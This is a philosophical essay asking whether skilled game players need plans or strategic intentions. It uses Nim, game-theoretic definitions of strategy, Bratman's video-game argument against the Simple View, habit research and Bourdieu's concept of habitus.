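# Strategies without strategic intentions: whether skilled players need plans to play well

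## Following a strategy and holding a plan

In everyday speech, a strategy is a way of doing something that a person has thought out beforehand. When a move turns out well, people tend to assume that the player intended the result. Suppose a chess player moves a knight to a quiet square, and fifteen moves later that knight decides the game. Must the player have planned this? Some philosophers think that acting strategically requires an intention to carry out the strategy, while others think that experience can train a player to make the right move without one. In the 1970s, the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu described moves that are organised like strategies but are not produced by a strategic intention. The dispute now involves philosophers of action, psychologists who study expert players, and researchers who study the internal workings of game-playing programs.

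Part of the trouble is that people use the same few words in several senses. From here on, a *strategy* is a pattern of responses to possible situations that tends to secure an end, whether or not anyone has it in mind. A *plan* is a course of action towards a future state which an agent represents and is committed to. It can be partial, as when someone decides in the morning to go to a concert that night and leaves the tickets for later. An *intention* is the state of being set on doing something or bringing something about. It differs from a desire in that people often want incompatible things, but it would be irrational to intend them both. A *strategic intention* is an intention to carry out a particular strategy, regarded as one of several possible strategies.

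A *disposition* is a readiness to respond in a certain way when the occasion arises. Drivers who lift a foot from the accelerator when a ball rolls into the road show an *anticipatory disposition*, because their response suits what is about to happen. They need not first picture the child who may run after the ball.

### What game theory calls a strategy

Game theory, the mathematical study of situations where the outcome depends on what several parties do, gives the most exact definition of a strategy. *Lecture 15* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2001), a set of notes for economics students at Princeton, uses the term *history* for the sequence of actions so far in a game. It defines a strategy as a function that assigns one of the available actions to every history after which it is the player's turn. The definition includes nothing about what the player wants, foresees or understands, so a printed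 list of histories and actions could satisfy it as well as a person could.

"Every" includes points that the strategy itself rules out. In one of Osborne and Rubinstein's examples, player 1 begins by choosing A or B, and B ends the game. After A, player 2 chooses C or D, and D ends the game. After C, player 1 chooses E or F. Player 1 has four strategies: AE, AF, BE and BF. BE and BF differ only in what player 1 would do at a point that choosing B rules out. Someone who has settled on B has finished planning, so Osborne and Rubinstein say that a strategy in their sense does not correspond to a plan of action. One interpretation they offer is that the extra instructions represent the other players' beliefs about what player 1 would do after departing from the plan. They admit that this makes it awkward to speak of "choosing" a strategy, since people don't usually choose beliefs.

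Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, had already argued that the conventional reading of "strategy" does not match the way game theorists use the word. He reads an equilibrium strategy (one that its player could not improve on while the others keep to theirs) as describing a plan of action together with the considerations that make the plan optimal. However, this is a proposal about how to interpret the mathematics, and the function is the same whoever or whatever carries it out.

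A strategy can even exist without anyone having found it. If a third repetition of a position ends a chess game in a draw, chess is a finite game, and Osborne and Rubinstein show that one of three things must be true: White has a strategy that guarantees a win, Black has one, or each side has a strategy that guarantees at least a draw. They prove this by working backwards from the end of the game, without identifying the strategy. Just before the end, the player to move picks the best result available, which determines the value of that position. This in turn determines the value of the position before it, and so on back to the opening move.

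Roy (2005), in *What does Game Theory have to do with Plans?*, thinks strategy and plan coincide for an ideal agent. He compares the strategies of game theory with plans as the philosopher Michael Bratman describes them, which are stable, guide later conduct, and are usually incomplete. Roy points out that plans are incomplete because people lack the time and brainpower to settle everything in advance. An ideal agent with unlimited memory and effortless computation could fill in all the instructions and then execute them mechanically, so its plan would simply be a strategy. This seems right, but it does not follow that everything which carries out a strategy has planned. For limited agents, Roy also gives plans a separate function, which is to reduce the options an agent has to consider.

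Game theorists who want intentions in their models have to add them. Suppose a player wants to surprise her opponent by doing whatever he does not expect. *Bayesian Games with Intentions* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2016) shows that the standard model of a game with uncertainty cannot express this preference, because players' beliefs in that model are about states of the world, and those states do not include strategies. The paper therefore gives each player an intended strategy and an actual one. These can differ, as when somebody intends to exercise and then doesn't. The paper also allows that the intended strategy may represent a default, or what people of a certain type typically do, rather than an intention in the ordinary sense.

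### One move in Nim, four players

Nim is a convenient example of this because its theory is complete. Two players take turns removing one or more objects from any one of several piles, and whoever takes the last object wins. Bouton (1901) gave the winning method and proved that it works in *Nim, A Game with a Complete Mathematical Theory*. The method uses the pile sizes written in binary, one under another. If every column contains an even number of ones, the position is what Bouton calls a safe combination, meaning that the player who has just left it can force a win.

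With piles of 3, 4 and 5 the columns look like this:

| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum without carrying | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The sum is 010, or 2 in decimal. The twos column is odd, so the position is not safe, and the player to move can win by making it safe. Only the pile of 3 has a one in the twos column, and changing that digit to a zero turns 3 into 1. Changing the same digit in the other piles would turn 4 into 6 or 5 into 7, but the rules do not let players add objects. Taking two objects from the pile of 3, which leaves 1, 4 and 5, is therefore the only one of the twelve legal moves that wins.

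Bouton showed that, given the sizes of two piles, only one size for the third makes the combination safe. An opponent who faces a safe combination must change exactly one pile, so any move spoils it. The other player can then always make the columns even again. Because the piles keep shrinking and an empty table counts as even, the player who keeps making the columns even takes the last object.

The best move in Nim doesn't depend on what happened earlier in the game, so a strategy can simply assign a move to each arrangement of the piles. Starting from piles of 3, 4 and 5, there are 119 arrangements that aren't empty. A winning move exists in 102 of them. The other 17 are safe combinations, and a player who follows Bouton's rule from the start will never face one on her own turn. The strategy must still assign a move to each of them, which is the same oddity as with BE and BF.

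Suppose four people each face piles of 3, 4 and 5, and each takes two from the pile of 3.

The guesser picks a move at random and, with one chance in twelve, happens to find the winning one. She could stay lucky for the whole game. If her opponent replies by taking two from the pile of 5, later takes the single object, and then takes one from a pile of two, she will face twelve, eight, five and three legal moves in turn, only one of which wins each time. She would pick all four winning moves by chance in about one in 1,440 such games. In that game she *conforms* to the strategy, because every move she makes is the one it prescribes. But she isn't following it, since nothing about her explains the success or would make it happen again.

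The table-reader has Bouton's printed list of the 35 safe combinations in which every pile is smaller than 16. She looks for a row she can reach by reducing one pile, finds 1, 4, 5, and takes two objects. She can do this reliably (with the extra rule that two equal piles are safe when the third pile is gone), and she does it because of a list that someone designed for success, so she is *following* a strategy. She doesn't need binary numbers or the proof. Bouton mentions a man in nearly this position, Paul E. More, who in October 1899 described to him a variant of the game and a correct method of play but could not prove that the method worked.

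The drilled player has played thousands of games while somebody corrected his mistakes, and he has neither a list nor a rule. When he sees piles of 3, 4 and 5, he reaches for the pile of 3. He may be able to say only that the move looked right, and he need not have thought about any later stage of the game. If his training covered enough positions, he too follows the strategy, since the training gave him these responses because they win. (In machine learning, such a mapping from situations to actions is called a policy.)

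The calculator works out what the opponent could do after each possible move. He finds that he can answer any reply to 1, 4, 5, and he decides to keep restoring the balance until the table is empty. He *holds a plan* because he represents a goal and a way to reach it, and has committed himself to that way. If he weighed this way of playing against others, he also has a strategic intention.

Looking ahead is separate from being committed to a course of action, so whether a player calculates doesn't settle whether he has a plan. A player could calculate afresh on every turn and decide only the present move, in which case he would look ahead without holding a plan for the rest of the game. The table-reader foresees no positions, but she may have decided before the game to go by the list and not by her hunches. That decision is a plan, though a minimal one, and even a strategic intention.

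An observer can't tell the table-reader, the drilled player and the calculator apart by their moves while the rules stay the same, but might if the rules changed. Bouton also treats the version in which whoever takes the last object loses. The safe combinations are the same until only piles of one are left, when an odd number of piles is safe and an even number is not. A drilled player with the old habits, or a table-reader with the old list, would play perfectly almost to the end, then leave two piles of one and lose. The calculator works out his moves from what counts as winning, so he can work them out again for the new rules. Changing the rules can show how a player produces his moves, but not whether he committed himself to any of them in advance.

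### Strategies as the contents of partial plans

In *Strategy (Part I)*, the philosopher Kenneth Silver (2021) tries to explain how strategies and plans are connected in general. Silver first considers whether they are the same thing and finds a difficulty on each side.

It seems possible to have a strategy without a plan, or a plan without a strategy. Halfway through a game, a player may notice that her moves fit together as a strategy she never set out to pursue. Silver's plan for Sunday is to wake up whenever he happens to, have brunch with friends, and perhaps write in the afternoon, but it would be odd to call this his strategy for Sunday. Nor does he need a strategy to fetch a glass of water at home.

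Silver considers a defensive reply to each case. The first is that the player with the unplanned strategy was at least acting on intentions, although she did not at first intend to conform to the strategy. The second is that there is a strategy for getting the glass of water, but it is too obvious to mention. The first reply shows less than it may seem to, because a player can have an intention for each move without having any strategic intention. The drilled Nim player intends to take two objects from the pile of 3. It doesn't follow that he intends to leave a safe combination, still less that he intends to win by leaving one every time.

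Silver's considered view depends on an ambiguity in the word "plan", which can mean either the thing represented or the state of mind of the person who has it. A strategy, for him, is a representation of a sequence or pattern of actions that might secure some end, not a state of mind. A plan is always somebody's, but there may be strategies that no one will ever recognise or act on. Strategies can therefore be the content of plans, typically partial ones, though not every plan has a strategy for its content. An agent adopts a strategy only where the goal seems reachable but not inevitable, there are options to weigh, and failure is a real risk. Blinking, for example, needs no strategy, because one achieves it just by blinking.

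This fits Nim well. The winning pattern did not depend on Bouton discovering it, and once he had, anyone could plan to follow it. Nim also illustrates Silver's distinction between how likely a strategy is to succeed if followed and how likely a given agent is to manage to follow it. Bouton's rule never fails from 3, 4 and 5, but a player doing binary sums in her head may make a mistake that a player with a list would not.

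Silver's account is less useful for the drilled player. Silver contrasts an agent who consciously adopts a strategy with one who "might haphazardly perform actions" that in fact lead to an end. The calculator fits the first description and the guesser fits the second. The drilled player fits neither, because he has not consciously adopted a strategy and his play is not haphazard. Silver asks whether habitual or subconscious behaviour can count as strategic, giving the example of a coping mechanism that keeps someone away from a past trauma, but leaves the question open.

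Lune (2003), in *A Theory of Strategy*, a master's thesis in philosophy, reserves the word "strategic" for behaviour in which an agent gathers information and deliberates in order to find a better practice than the present one. By that standard, only the calculator plays Nim strategically. Lune uses "agent" more broadly, and applies it even to the spinning governor that regulates a steam engine, within its own small domain. He wants a single usage for war, business and game theory, which is reasonable, but restricting the word "strategic" doesn't settle whether the drilled player's responses form a strategy. The philosopher Peter Danielson, on whom Lune draws, counts each fixed disposition of his artificial players as a strategy, for instance the disposition to cooperate only with other cooperators.

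### Strategies that emerge and strategies that evolve

Management researchers encountered unplanned strategies in practice, since what a company does over twenty years often bears little relation to its planning documents. Henry Mintzberg first defined strategy as a pattern in a stream of decisions. In *Tracking Strategies*, he describes it as a pattern in a stream of actions, meaning the strategy an organisation has actually pursued. This definition let him trace strategies through an organisation's record, usually over three or four decades and in one case over a century and a half. His early cases included Volkswagenwerk from 1934 to 1974 and the United States government in Vietnam.

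According to the Institute for Manufacturing's *Mintzberg's 5 Ps for Strategy*, people develop a strategy as a plan deliberately, before the actions it applies to. A strategy as a pattern need not be deliberate or made in advance. Plans may never be carried out, and patterns may appear that nobody conceived beforehand. Mintzberg calls these unplanned strategies *emergent*. In his *Learning Strategy*, they come up like weeds in a garden, as people make decisions one at a time and learn from them, and the decisions gradually combine into something consistent. Chia and Mackay (2023), in *Strategy-In-Practices*, likewise look for the source of a firm's effectiveness in the know-how built up through its shared practices.

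Suppose the salespeople of a firm find, one after another, that hospitals are easy customers, and ten years later the firm is a hospital supplier. Nobody planned that outcome, but the case doesn't show skill without plans, because each salesperson may have planned each sale with care. It shows only the absence of one large plan. Consistency alone is also not enough for a strategy as defined here. A firm that always cuts its prices too late has a pattern in its decisions, but the pattern secures nothing. A historian who knows how things turned out will find some pattern in almost any record, and needs a further argument to show that the pattern persisted because it worked.

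That argument comes from evolutionary biology and doesn't require a planner. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the *evolutionarily stable strategy* in 1973. Here a strategy is an inherited way of behaving, and payoffs are measured in offspring. If E(S, T) is the payoff to an animal that plays S against one that plays T, then S is evolutionarily stable when, for every alternative T, either E(S, S) is greater than E(T, S), or the two are equal and E(S, T) is greater than E(T, T). This means that when nearly all animals play S, a rare newcomer that plays anything else leaves fewer descendants.

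The standard example is a contest over food worth V, in which an animal can fight (play "hawk") or display and then give way to a fighter (play "dove"). When two hawks fight, the winner gets V and the loser loses C. Two doves each get half the food on average. If V is 2 and C is 4, a hawk gets 2 against a dove and an average of −1 against another hawk, while a dove gets 0 against a hawk and an average of 1 against another dove. Each behavior therefore spreads when everybody else plays the other. The stable strategy is to play hawk with probability V/C, here one half, when both behaviors average 0.5.

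No animal has to know any of this. Selection preserved the behaviour because of its effects, so the animal follows the strategy in the sense given above and does not merely conform to it. The table-reader may not understand her strategy either, but whoever wrote her table did, and the drilled player had somebody to correct him. No one designed the evolved strategy or corrected the animal. Roy, who equates plans with strategies in the case of ideal agents, sets evolutionary game theory aside and leaves open whether his argument applies there. It is hard to see how it could, because the argument depends on an agent who has adopted the strategy.

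### Aim, plan and awareness

When people ask whether a player "meant" a good move, they may be asking whether the player had an aim, whether the player had a plan for reaching it, or whether the player was aware of either. The answers are largely independent. The drilled Nim player may want very much to win and know that he does, but have no plan beyond the next move. Someone who habitually avoids every reminder of an accident may have an aim that she would sincerely deny. In 1940, visitors to the New York World's Fair could play Nim against an electrical machine made by Westinghouse, and few of them beat it. The machine followed a strategy on any reasonable reading, but we cannot tell from the quality of its moves whether it had an aim.

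A player's own account is better evidence on some of these points than on others. If a strong player says that she simply saw the move, that is good evidence that she was not aware of a plan, weaker evidence that she had none, and almost no evidence of whether she had an aim.

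## The case that acting strategically requires intentions

The drilled Nim player wins without having planned the positions he leaves behind him. A philosopher of action might object that he didn't take those two objects by accident, and that people intend what they do on purpose. Set out in steps, the objection is:

1. To act strategically is to act intentionally.
2. To do something intentionally, a person must intend to do it.
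3. What a strategist intends is a future state, such as having won the game.
4. So nobody acts strategically without an intention aimed at a future state.

Most of the debate has been about premise 2, which Bratman named the Simple View. Premises 1 and 3 are both ambiguous, though they look less controversial. On their easiest readings, the conclusion is true but not very informative about skill.

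### Asking a player why

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe proposed a test for intentional action in her 1957 book *Intention*. An action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the person's reason for acting. A person rejects the question if she answers "I didn't know I was doing that", but accepts it if she answers "no particular reason", because she allows that she could have had one.

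In Anscombe's best-known example, a man pumps poisoned water into the tank that supplies a house. Moving his arm, working the pump, filling the tank and poisoning the people in the house are four descriptions of one action. If he knows nothing about the poison, he fills the tank intentionally but does not poison anyone intentionally.

The same thing happens in Nim. If somebody asks the drilled player why he took two objects from the pile of three, he may answer that he wanted to win, or just that it looked right. If they ask why he left an even number of ones in every binary column, he will say he didn't know he had. His move is intentional under the description "taking two objects", but not under the description "leaving a safe combination".

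Premise 1 could therefore mean that a strategic move is intentional under some description, which seems right for human players. It could also mean that the player intends the move as a step in the strategy it belongs to. The second reading would support a much stronger conclusion, but it assumes that the drilled player doesn't act strategically, which is the point in dispute.

*Strategy (Part I)* leaves open whether acting strategically requires a strategy that the action is part of, or whether it is enough to act in a calculated way, with no strategy at all. Silver also observes that people often say "strategically" when they mean "on purpose". In that usage premise 1 is a truism, but it is no longer about strategies. Whichever reading we choose, the premise can't cover everything that follows a strategy. An animal that plays hawk half the time follows an evolved strategy, and we can say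 so without settling whether it has intentions.

### What makes a state an intention

Anscombe began with intentional action and tried to understand intention through it. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) instead begins with intentions about the future, such as the intention to start one's car later today. He thinks these are distinctive states of mind that we can't reduce to desires and beliefs, because they belong to plans that people use to coordinate what they do over time and with each other.

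In his 1987 book on planning, Bratman attributes three features to intentions. They resist reconsideration, they control conduct rather than merely influencing it, and they feed into further reasoning. If a chess player decides on move 12 to attack on the king's side, and so forms this intention, she won't reconsider it on every move without a reason. She will push the pawns when the time comes. She will also have to work out how to bring her queen across, and she will tend to reject a queen exchange that would end her attack. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) describes these last two effects by saying that partial plans pose problems of means and filter the solutions. A player who would merely like to attack might do none of this.

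Unlike desires, intentions must also be consistent with one another. Bratman's more precise version of this demand is *strong consistency*, which means it should be possible to carry out all of one's intentions together in a world where one's beliefs are true. His argument against the Simple View depends on strong consistency.

Not every intentional action is planned. John Searle, in his 1983 book *Intentionality*, therefore distinguished a *prior intention*, which someone forms before acting, from an *intention in action*, which is present while they act. A man thinking about a problem may suddenly get up and pace around the room. He had no prior intention to pace, but on Searle's view he has an intention in action while he does it. The same is true of a driver who changes gear on the way to the office.

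The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie distinguishes three levels of intention. A person forms a *distal* intention, such as the decision to attack on the king's side, ahead of time and often after deliberating. A *proximal* intention fits the action to the present situation, such as the intention to move this knight to that square now. A *motor* intention specifies the movement, including the grip and the path of the hand. All three can operate at once, but a distal intention need not precede every action.

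These distinctions help premise 2, since the claim that every intentional action involves an intention is easier to believe if an intention in action is enough. But they also make the conclusion weaker. The drilled Nim player presumably has a motor intention as he reaches for the pile of 3, and perhaps a proximal intention to take two objects, but neither intention refers to the end of the game.

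### Two targets and one hit

Bratman argues against the Simple View with three versions of a video game. In the first, a player guides a missile towards a target. He is good at such games, but this one is difficult and he doubts he will succeed. He hits the target in just the way he was trying to, and largely through skill. It seems clear that he hits it intentionally. This version is consistent with the Simple View, because he can intend to hit the target while doubting that he will.

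In the second version, the ambidextrous player plays two games at once, one with each hand, and each game has its own target. He hits target 1 and misses target 2. He still hits target 1 intentionally, and the Simple View implies that he intended to. Since he was trying just as hard to hit target 2, with the same skill and the same doubts, he must have intended to hit that one as well. This is also acceptable, as nothing prevents him from hitting both.

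Then Bratman links the games. If both targets are about to be hit at the same moment, the machines shut down. Hitting either target earns a reward, and the player knows he cannot hit both. He decides trying for both is still his best chance of a reward, and he hits target 1.

His decision can be sensible. Suppose he fires once at each target at the same moment, each shot independently has a chance *p* of being on course, and using both hands doesn't spoil his aim. If he plays only one game, his chance of a reward is *p*. If he plays both, he gets the reward when exactly one shot is on course. The probability of that is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is greater than *p* whenever *p* is less than one half. If *p* is 0.3, playing both games raises his chance from 30% to 42%, even though the machines will shut down 9% of the time.

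The player hits target 1 intentionally, so on the Simple View he intends to hit it. By symmetry, he also intends to hit target 2. But he knows that he can't hit both, so his intentions are not strongly consistent and he is irrational. Since he isn't in fact irrational, the Simple View is false.

One could object that strong consistency applies only to intentions about the future. Bratman replies that the player may have planned in the morning to play these games, and that when he sits down to play, the intentions he formed then are still part of his plan for the day. We also don't hold beliefs about the present to a lower standard of consistency than beliefs about the future. Another objection is that the reward gives the player a good reason to have inconsistent intentions. But to get the reward he only has to try for each target, and Bratman thinks he can do that without intending outright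 to hit each one.

A defender might also say that the player intentionally hits *one of the targets*, which he can consistently intend to do. That description would fit some similar cases, such as someone aiming a single gun at two targets that stand close together, hoping to hit one or the other. But Bratman's player watches each target separately and corrects each missile by what he sees. His attempt on target 1 ends when he sees that he has hit that particular target.

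Bratman concludes that a person who does something intentionally must intend *something*, but not necessarily that thing. The player may intend to try for target 1 and to try for target 2, or to hit each one if he can. Bratman says that hitting target 1 is then in the *motivational potential* of the intention, meaning that the player can hit it intentionally while carrying out the intention. Roughly, he hits the target intentionally in this case if he wants to hit it, intends to try for that reason, and then hits it through his skill in the way he was trying to.

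Bratman acknowledges that the phrase "motivational potential" is a placeholder for a fuller theory and does not explain why an action is intentional. Another of his examples is closer to skilled play than the video games are. A basketball player who intends to shoot a jump shot knows that he will have to stop on his left foot. He need not intend to stop on it, because a skilled player's intentions are usually at a level of abstraction that suits his skills. Yet he may stop on that foot intentionally, most clearly if he has recently injured it and notices what he is doing. If this is right, a player's intentional actions can be more detailed than his intentions.

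### In defence of the Simple View

The philosopher Hugh McCann thinks that whatever guides the player's missiles towards each target is an intention, because it gives him a settled objective, which is what an intention does. He objects that calling this state a goal, or an intention to try, adds an unnecessary item to our list of mental states and makes it irrational to intend things that it is rational to pursue. He also thinks that the substitute gains nothing, because it is subject to the same demands of consistency that led Bratman to introduce it.

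This reply has some force, because it is strange to say that a player does not intend to hit a target when he is doing his best to hit it and adjusts his hand whenever the missile drifts. But if he intends to hit this target and also intends to hit the other one, either he is irrational or the demand for consistency needs revising.

*An alternative norm of intention consistency* (Núñez 2020) revises the usual norm, which forbids a person to intend two ends that she believes to be incompatible. The revised norm forbids her to intend an end if she believes that *intending it* would prevent another end that she intends. Bratman's player believes that hitting target 1 would stop him from hitting target 2, but he doesn't believe that merely intending to hit target 1 would, since he will probably miss. He can therefore intend to hit both. If target 1 were so easy that he was sure to hit it once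 he intended to, that intention would stop him from hitting target 2, and intending both would be irrational even by the revised norm.

Philosophers have already accepted a similar revision for means, which makes this one seem less arbitrary. In an example Núñez borrows from John Broome, someone intends to fly to Venice tomorrow and has to wake at six to do it. A neighbour's donkey wakes him at six every day, so he need not intend to wake then. The requirement depends on whether he believes that he has to *intend* the means, and Núñez applies the same thought to incompatible ends. He argues only that people who find Bratman's player rational can still accept a norm of consistency, not that we should abandon the older norm.

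In *Simply, false*, Di Nucci (2009) defends Bratman against five objections, including McCann's, and concludes that none works. It seems to me that the two-target case is good evidence against the Simple View only for those who already accept the older norm, and that McCann's point about the role of intention remains a reason to doubt it.

Even if McCann is right that people intend whatever they do intentionally, the drilled Nim player doesn't intend to leave a safe combination, because he doesn't do *that* intentionally. On the Simple View he intends each of his moves, but it doesn't follow that he intends to carry out a strategy he doesn't know about.

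### Does a strategist intend a future state?

Premise 3 is trivially true if it covers any future state, however near. Bratman points out that even intending to start one's car *now* means intending to do something that continues a little way into the future. In that sense the drilled player intends a future state in which he is holding two objects. To be interesting, the premise must refer to something further off, such as a won game or a particular position ten moves later.

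It isn't obvious that players can intend such things. Núñez elsewhere discusses limits that philosophers have put on what a person can intend. Perhaps we can intend only our own actions, or only what we believe we control, or only what we believe our intention will settle. The player who calculates in the Nim example meets even the last of these conditions, since he knows that he can force a win from piles of 3, 4 and 5. An ordinary chess player doesn't know at the start of a game that she can force a win, so on the stricter views she can intend to play for a win, and hope to win, but she cannot intend to win.

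Partial plans fit the premise better. Our player who decides on move 12 to attack on the king's side has a future state in view, although a vague one. As Roy explains in his account of Bratman, plans have a hierarchy, with specific intentions under general ones. Somebody who intends to get a doctorate can choose the topic and the supervisor later. Even someone who could fill in a plan has good reasons to leave it unfinished. *Strategy (Part I)* cites Justin Snedegar's argument that very specific plans are more likely to need abandoning when new information arrives, and a chess opponent provides new information on every move. But the more a player leaves open, the less of her skill the plan can explain. Many weak players also decide to attack on the king's side but lack the ability to find the moves.

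A player might have a standing policy of striking in the centre when attacked on the flank. Bratman regards policies as general intentions that apply whenever the occasion arises. This player has a strategic intention, since his policy is a pattern of responses that he has adopted in preference to others, but the policy doesn't describe any future state of the board. As Bratman uses the term, a conditional intention is fulfilled if its condition never comes about, so the player can fulfil his policy through an entire game in which nobody attacks him on the flank. He presumably adopted the policy because he wants to win, but that goal is not part of the policy's content.

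Compare him with a player whose coach corrected her until the central counterattack looked natural. She makes the same moves, but she never adopted the maxim and might not recognise it. After ten years, the first player may have forgotten the maxim and, like her, have only the habit. We could say that he still has the intention but no longer thinks about it, or that his training now produces the moves without it. I doubt we could tell which from his moves alone.

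### Habits without a decision

In their *Introduction* to a collection of papers on habitual action, Bermúdez and Felletti (2021) initially define a habit as a disposition to produce a well-practised behaviour in the presence of familiar cues. They reject the idea that such behaviour rigidly copies what the person did before. Someone who picks up a coffee cup out of habit adjusts their reach and grip to where the cup is today. People can also use a habit for a new purpose, as when a driver relies on her driving habits to reach a restaurant where she has never been.

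In Bermúdez and Felletti's summary, Pacherie and Myrto Mylopoulos explain this by proposing that practice joins simple movements into larger units, each with a fixed structure and a few settings that can vary. An intention can adjust the settings without specifying every movement. For example, a person signing an important document can decide to write more slowly and leave the shapes of the letters to habit. One intention can therefore govern a long stretch of behaviour, which helps anyone who thinks a skilled player needs some intentions but not many.

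Some researchers think that an intention triggers every habitual action. Bermúdez and Felletti disagree, because familiar surroundings can also trigger a habit directly. Di Nucci (2013) gives an example in *Mindlessness*. You are driving your partner to the airport, and the first part of the route is also your way to work. Where the routes split, you turn towards work, although you haven't forgotten the airport and have no intention of going to work. The turn belongs to a pattern that reliably gets you to work on other days, but today it conflicts with your only relevant plan.

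It is harder to say whether you turned intentionally. Di Nucci's general view is that habitual and skilled actions are usually fully intentional, even when the agent neither deliberates nor is aware of what she is doing. On that view, many intentional actions have no matching intention. McCann, however, thought it far from obvious that routine acts such as changing gear violate the Simple View.

Bratman was unsure whether spontaneous actions require intentions. When you catch a ball that someone unexpectedly throws you, you catch it intentionally, whereas blinking at it is a reflex. But perhaps you had no intention to do anything. He wondered whether a general intention to protect oneself from flying objects might explain the catch, but left the question for another occasion. Later critics have gone further. Ann Bumpus, for instance, ties intentions to planning and reasoning about means,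 and concludes that many spontaneous intentional actions involve no intentions.

In *Folk psychology and proximal intentions*, Mele, Nadelhoffer and Khoudary (2021) tested whether ordinary speakers agree with the critics. They surveyed American adults online, with 197 participants in one survey and 231 in another after attention checks. Participants read short stories, eight of which appeared in both surveys, and rated statements about them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In one story, Greg turns left on his usual way to work and uses his turn signal out of habit. The average rating was 6.07 for the statement that he intended to use it and 5.97 for the statement that he used it intentionally. When the second survey asked whether he "had an intention to do that right then", the average was still 5.62. Across the eight shared stories, no more than about 6% of responses treated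 an action as intentional but not intended, or the reverse.

This finding is a problem for anyone who says that the ordinary concept of intention applies only where there is planning. It is weaker evidence about Greg's actual mental states, which Mele has argued elsewhere are partly a question for neuroscience. Each participant also rated both statements about the same action, which may have encouraged matching answers.

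Another story bears more directly on strategy. Carlos, a volunteer in an experiment, presses an orange button, which produces a brain wave of type Q. Participants agreed that he intended to press the button but firmly denied that he intended to produce the brain wave, with an average rating of 2.08. The drilled Nim player likewise produces safe combinations without knowing it. But the brain wave has nothing to do with why Carlos presses the button, whereas the drilled player learned his moves because they leave safe combinations. That history makes his play a case of following a strategy, but it doesn't give him an intention to follow one.

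### Whether the aim of winning is enough

Perhaps the drilled player needs only one intention throughout the game, to win or at least to try to, rather than a separate one for each move. His moves would then be intentional because he makes them while carrying out that intention, just as the basketball player stops on his left foot in the course of shooting.

The comparison with basketball is imperfect because stopping on the left foot is part of a single movement, while a Nim player faces new options on every turn and takes one. It is natural to say that he intends each move as he makes it, at least in Searle's sense. This is compatible with the proposal that his aim of winning, together with his training, is enough to make his play purposeful, whether or not he also intends each move.

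For this to be true, his aim must affect what he does. It isn't enough that he wants to win and his hand happens to go to the right pile. Suppose he is playing against a small child and decides to let her win. If he can hold back the trained response, his aim has some control over his habits, but if he keeps making winning moves in spite of himself, he is more like the driver who turns towards work. A player may pass this test without knowing how to lose efficiently, since he only has to stop playing as he was trained to.

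Even then, the aim does not explain his success, because the guesser may want to win just as much as he does. She too takes two objects from the pile of 3 with the intention of winning, but his training leads him to make the winning move reliably. If acting strategically means making good moves for the sake of winning, his training explains why his moves are good, and his intention gives them their purpose.

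Some philosophers would object to treating the intention as a separate ingredient. *Disjunctivism about Intending* holds that a person who acts with an intention is either doing the thing intentionally or trying and failing to do it, and that these two cases need not share a plan-like state of mind. *Intentions in ecological psychology*, which draws on Anscombe, likewise questions whether intentions must be internal states that represent something. On views like these, saying that the drilled player has an intention describes how the parts of his action fit together and what reasons he could give for it, without implying that a representation of victory lies behind each move.

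The opening argument therefore supports a weaker claim than its conclusion suggests. A person who acts strategically may well need some intention, and the critics' best counterexamples, such as the unexpected catch, are too brief to show that anyone could play a whole game without one. But that intention may be to win, to try to win, or just to take two objects from the pile of three. It need not be to carry out the strategy that the player's moves follow.

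## Bourdieu on strategies that nobody intends

Bourdieu held that people's moves commonly form strategies they never set out to follow. In *Structures and the Habitus* (Bourdieu, 2013), the second chapter of his *Outline of a Theory of Practice*, he describes series of moves that are "objectively organized as strategies without being the product of a genuine strategic intention". (The book came out in French in 1972 and in English in 1977; 2013 is the date of the online edition.) By "objectively" he means that an observer can find the strategy in what people do, whatever they intend. He was thinking of cases like the Algerian families marrying off their children at the end of the previous chapter, *The objective limits of objectivism*.

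Bourdieu's test for a genuine strategic intention is demanding, because it requires people to see their strategy as one of several possible ones. Suppose a girl has learned only one way to open a chess game: bring out her knights and bishops, castle, and then push a pawn in the centre. She recites these steps to herself as she plays them. She has a plan, but it has never occurred to her that anyone could open differently, so by Bourdieu's test she has no strategic intention. Showing that people lack strategic intentions therefore doesn't show that they lack plans. Bourdieu also makes the wider claim that people's actions can suit their goals without any conscious aim, and to support it he needs to explain where such actions come from.

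### How habitus is meant to work

Bourdieu's account depends on *habitus*, his word for the lasting dispositions that people acquire through experience and that generate their perceptions and actions. These dispositions carry over from one area of life to another. In *Bourdieu and conscious deliberation*, Mead quotes Bourdieu's recollection that he saw the same attitude towards the future in how peasants developed their farms and how they educated their children.

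A child grows up in conditions where some things usually happen and others hardly ever do. She picks up these regularities through her family, from how men and women divide the work, what her parents worry about, and sayings such as "that's not for the likes of us". Over the years she acquires dispositions to notice certain things, like certain things, and find certain conduct reasonable.

People's hopes come to fit their chances. Bourdieu quotes Hume's remark that a desire vanishes once we learn that we cannot satisfy it, and Marx's that a person with no money for travel has no real need to travel. If children from a poor district seldom reach university and seldom want to, most of them have never considered going, and we needn't suppose that they worked out the odds.

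When she acts, her situation usually resembles the ones that formed her, so her inclinations tend to suit it. She may do something she has never done before, and Bourdieu speaks of regulated improvisation. In his view, the results of similar actions in the past formed her disposition, though an observer may think that she chose the action for its result. The action will have a similar result only as long as the conditions last. Similarly, the drilled Nim player takes two objects from the pile of 3 because of earlier games, and the move wins because the rules are still the same.

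Habitus is also supposed to explain how people act in concert when nobody has arranged it. Bourdieu borrows an image from Leibniz, who asked how two clocks could always agree. They might influence each other, a workman might keep correcting them, or their maker might have built them so well that they keep the same time. People who grew up in the same conditions are like the well-built clocks. They understand each other's conduct at once, without asking what anyone meant by it. Bourdieu says such conduct has an *objective intention*, a meaning that goes beyond what the person had in mind, as when a witty remark surprises the person who makes it. The phrase is unfortunate, because an objective intention is closer to the sense a move makes in a game, and is not a state of being set on something.

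### Mechanism and finalism

Bourdieu meant the concept to avoid two errors, which he names in *Pascalovské meditace* (Bourdieu, 2023), the Czech edition of his *Pascalian Meditations*. *Mechanism* is the view that action is the mechanical effect of external causes. *Finalism* is the view that people act freely and consciously after calculating chances and profits.

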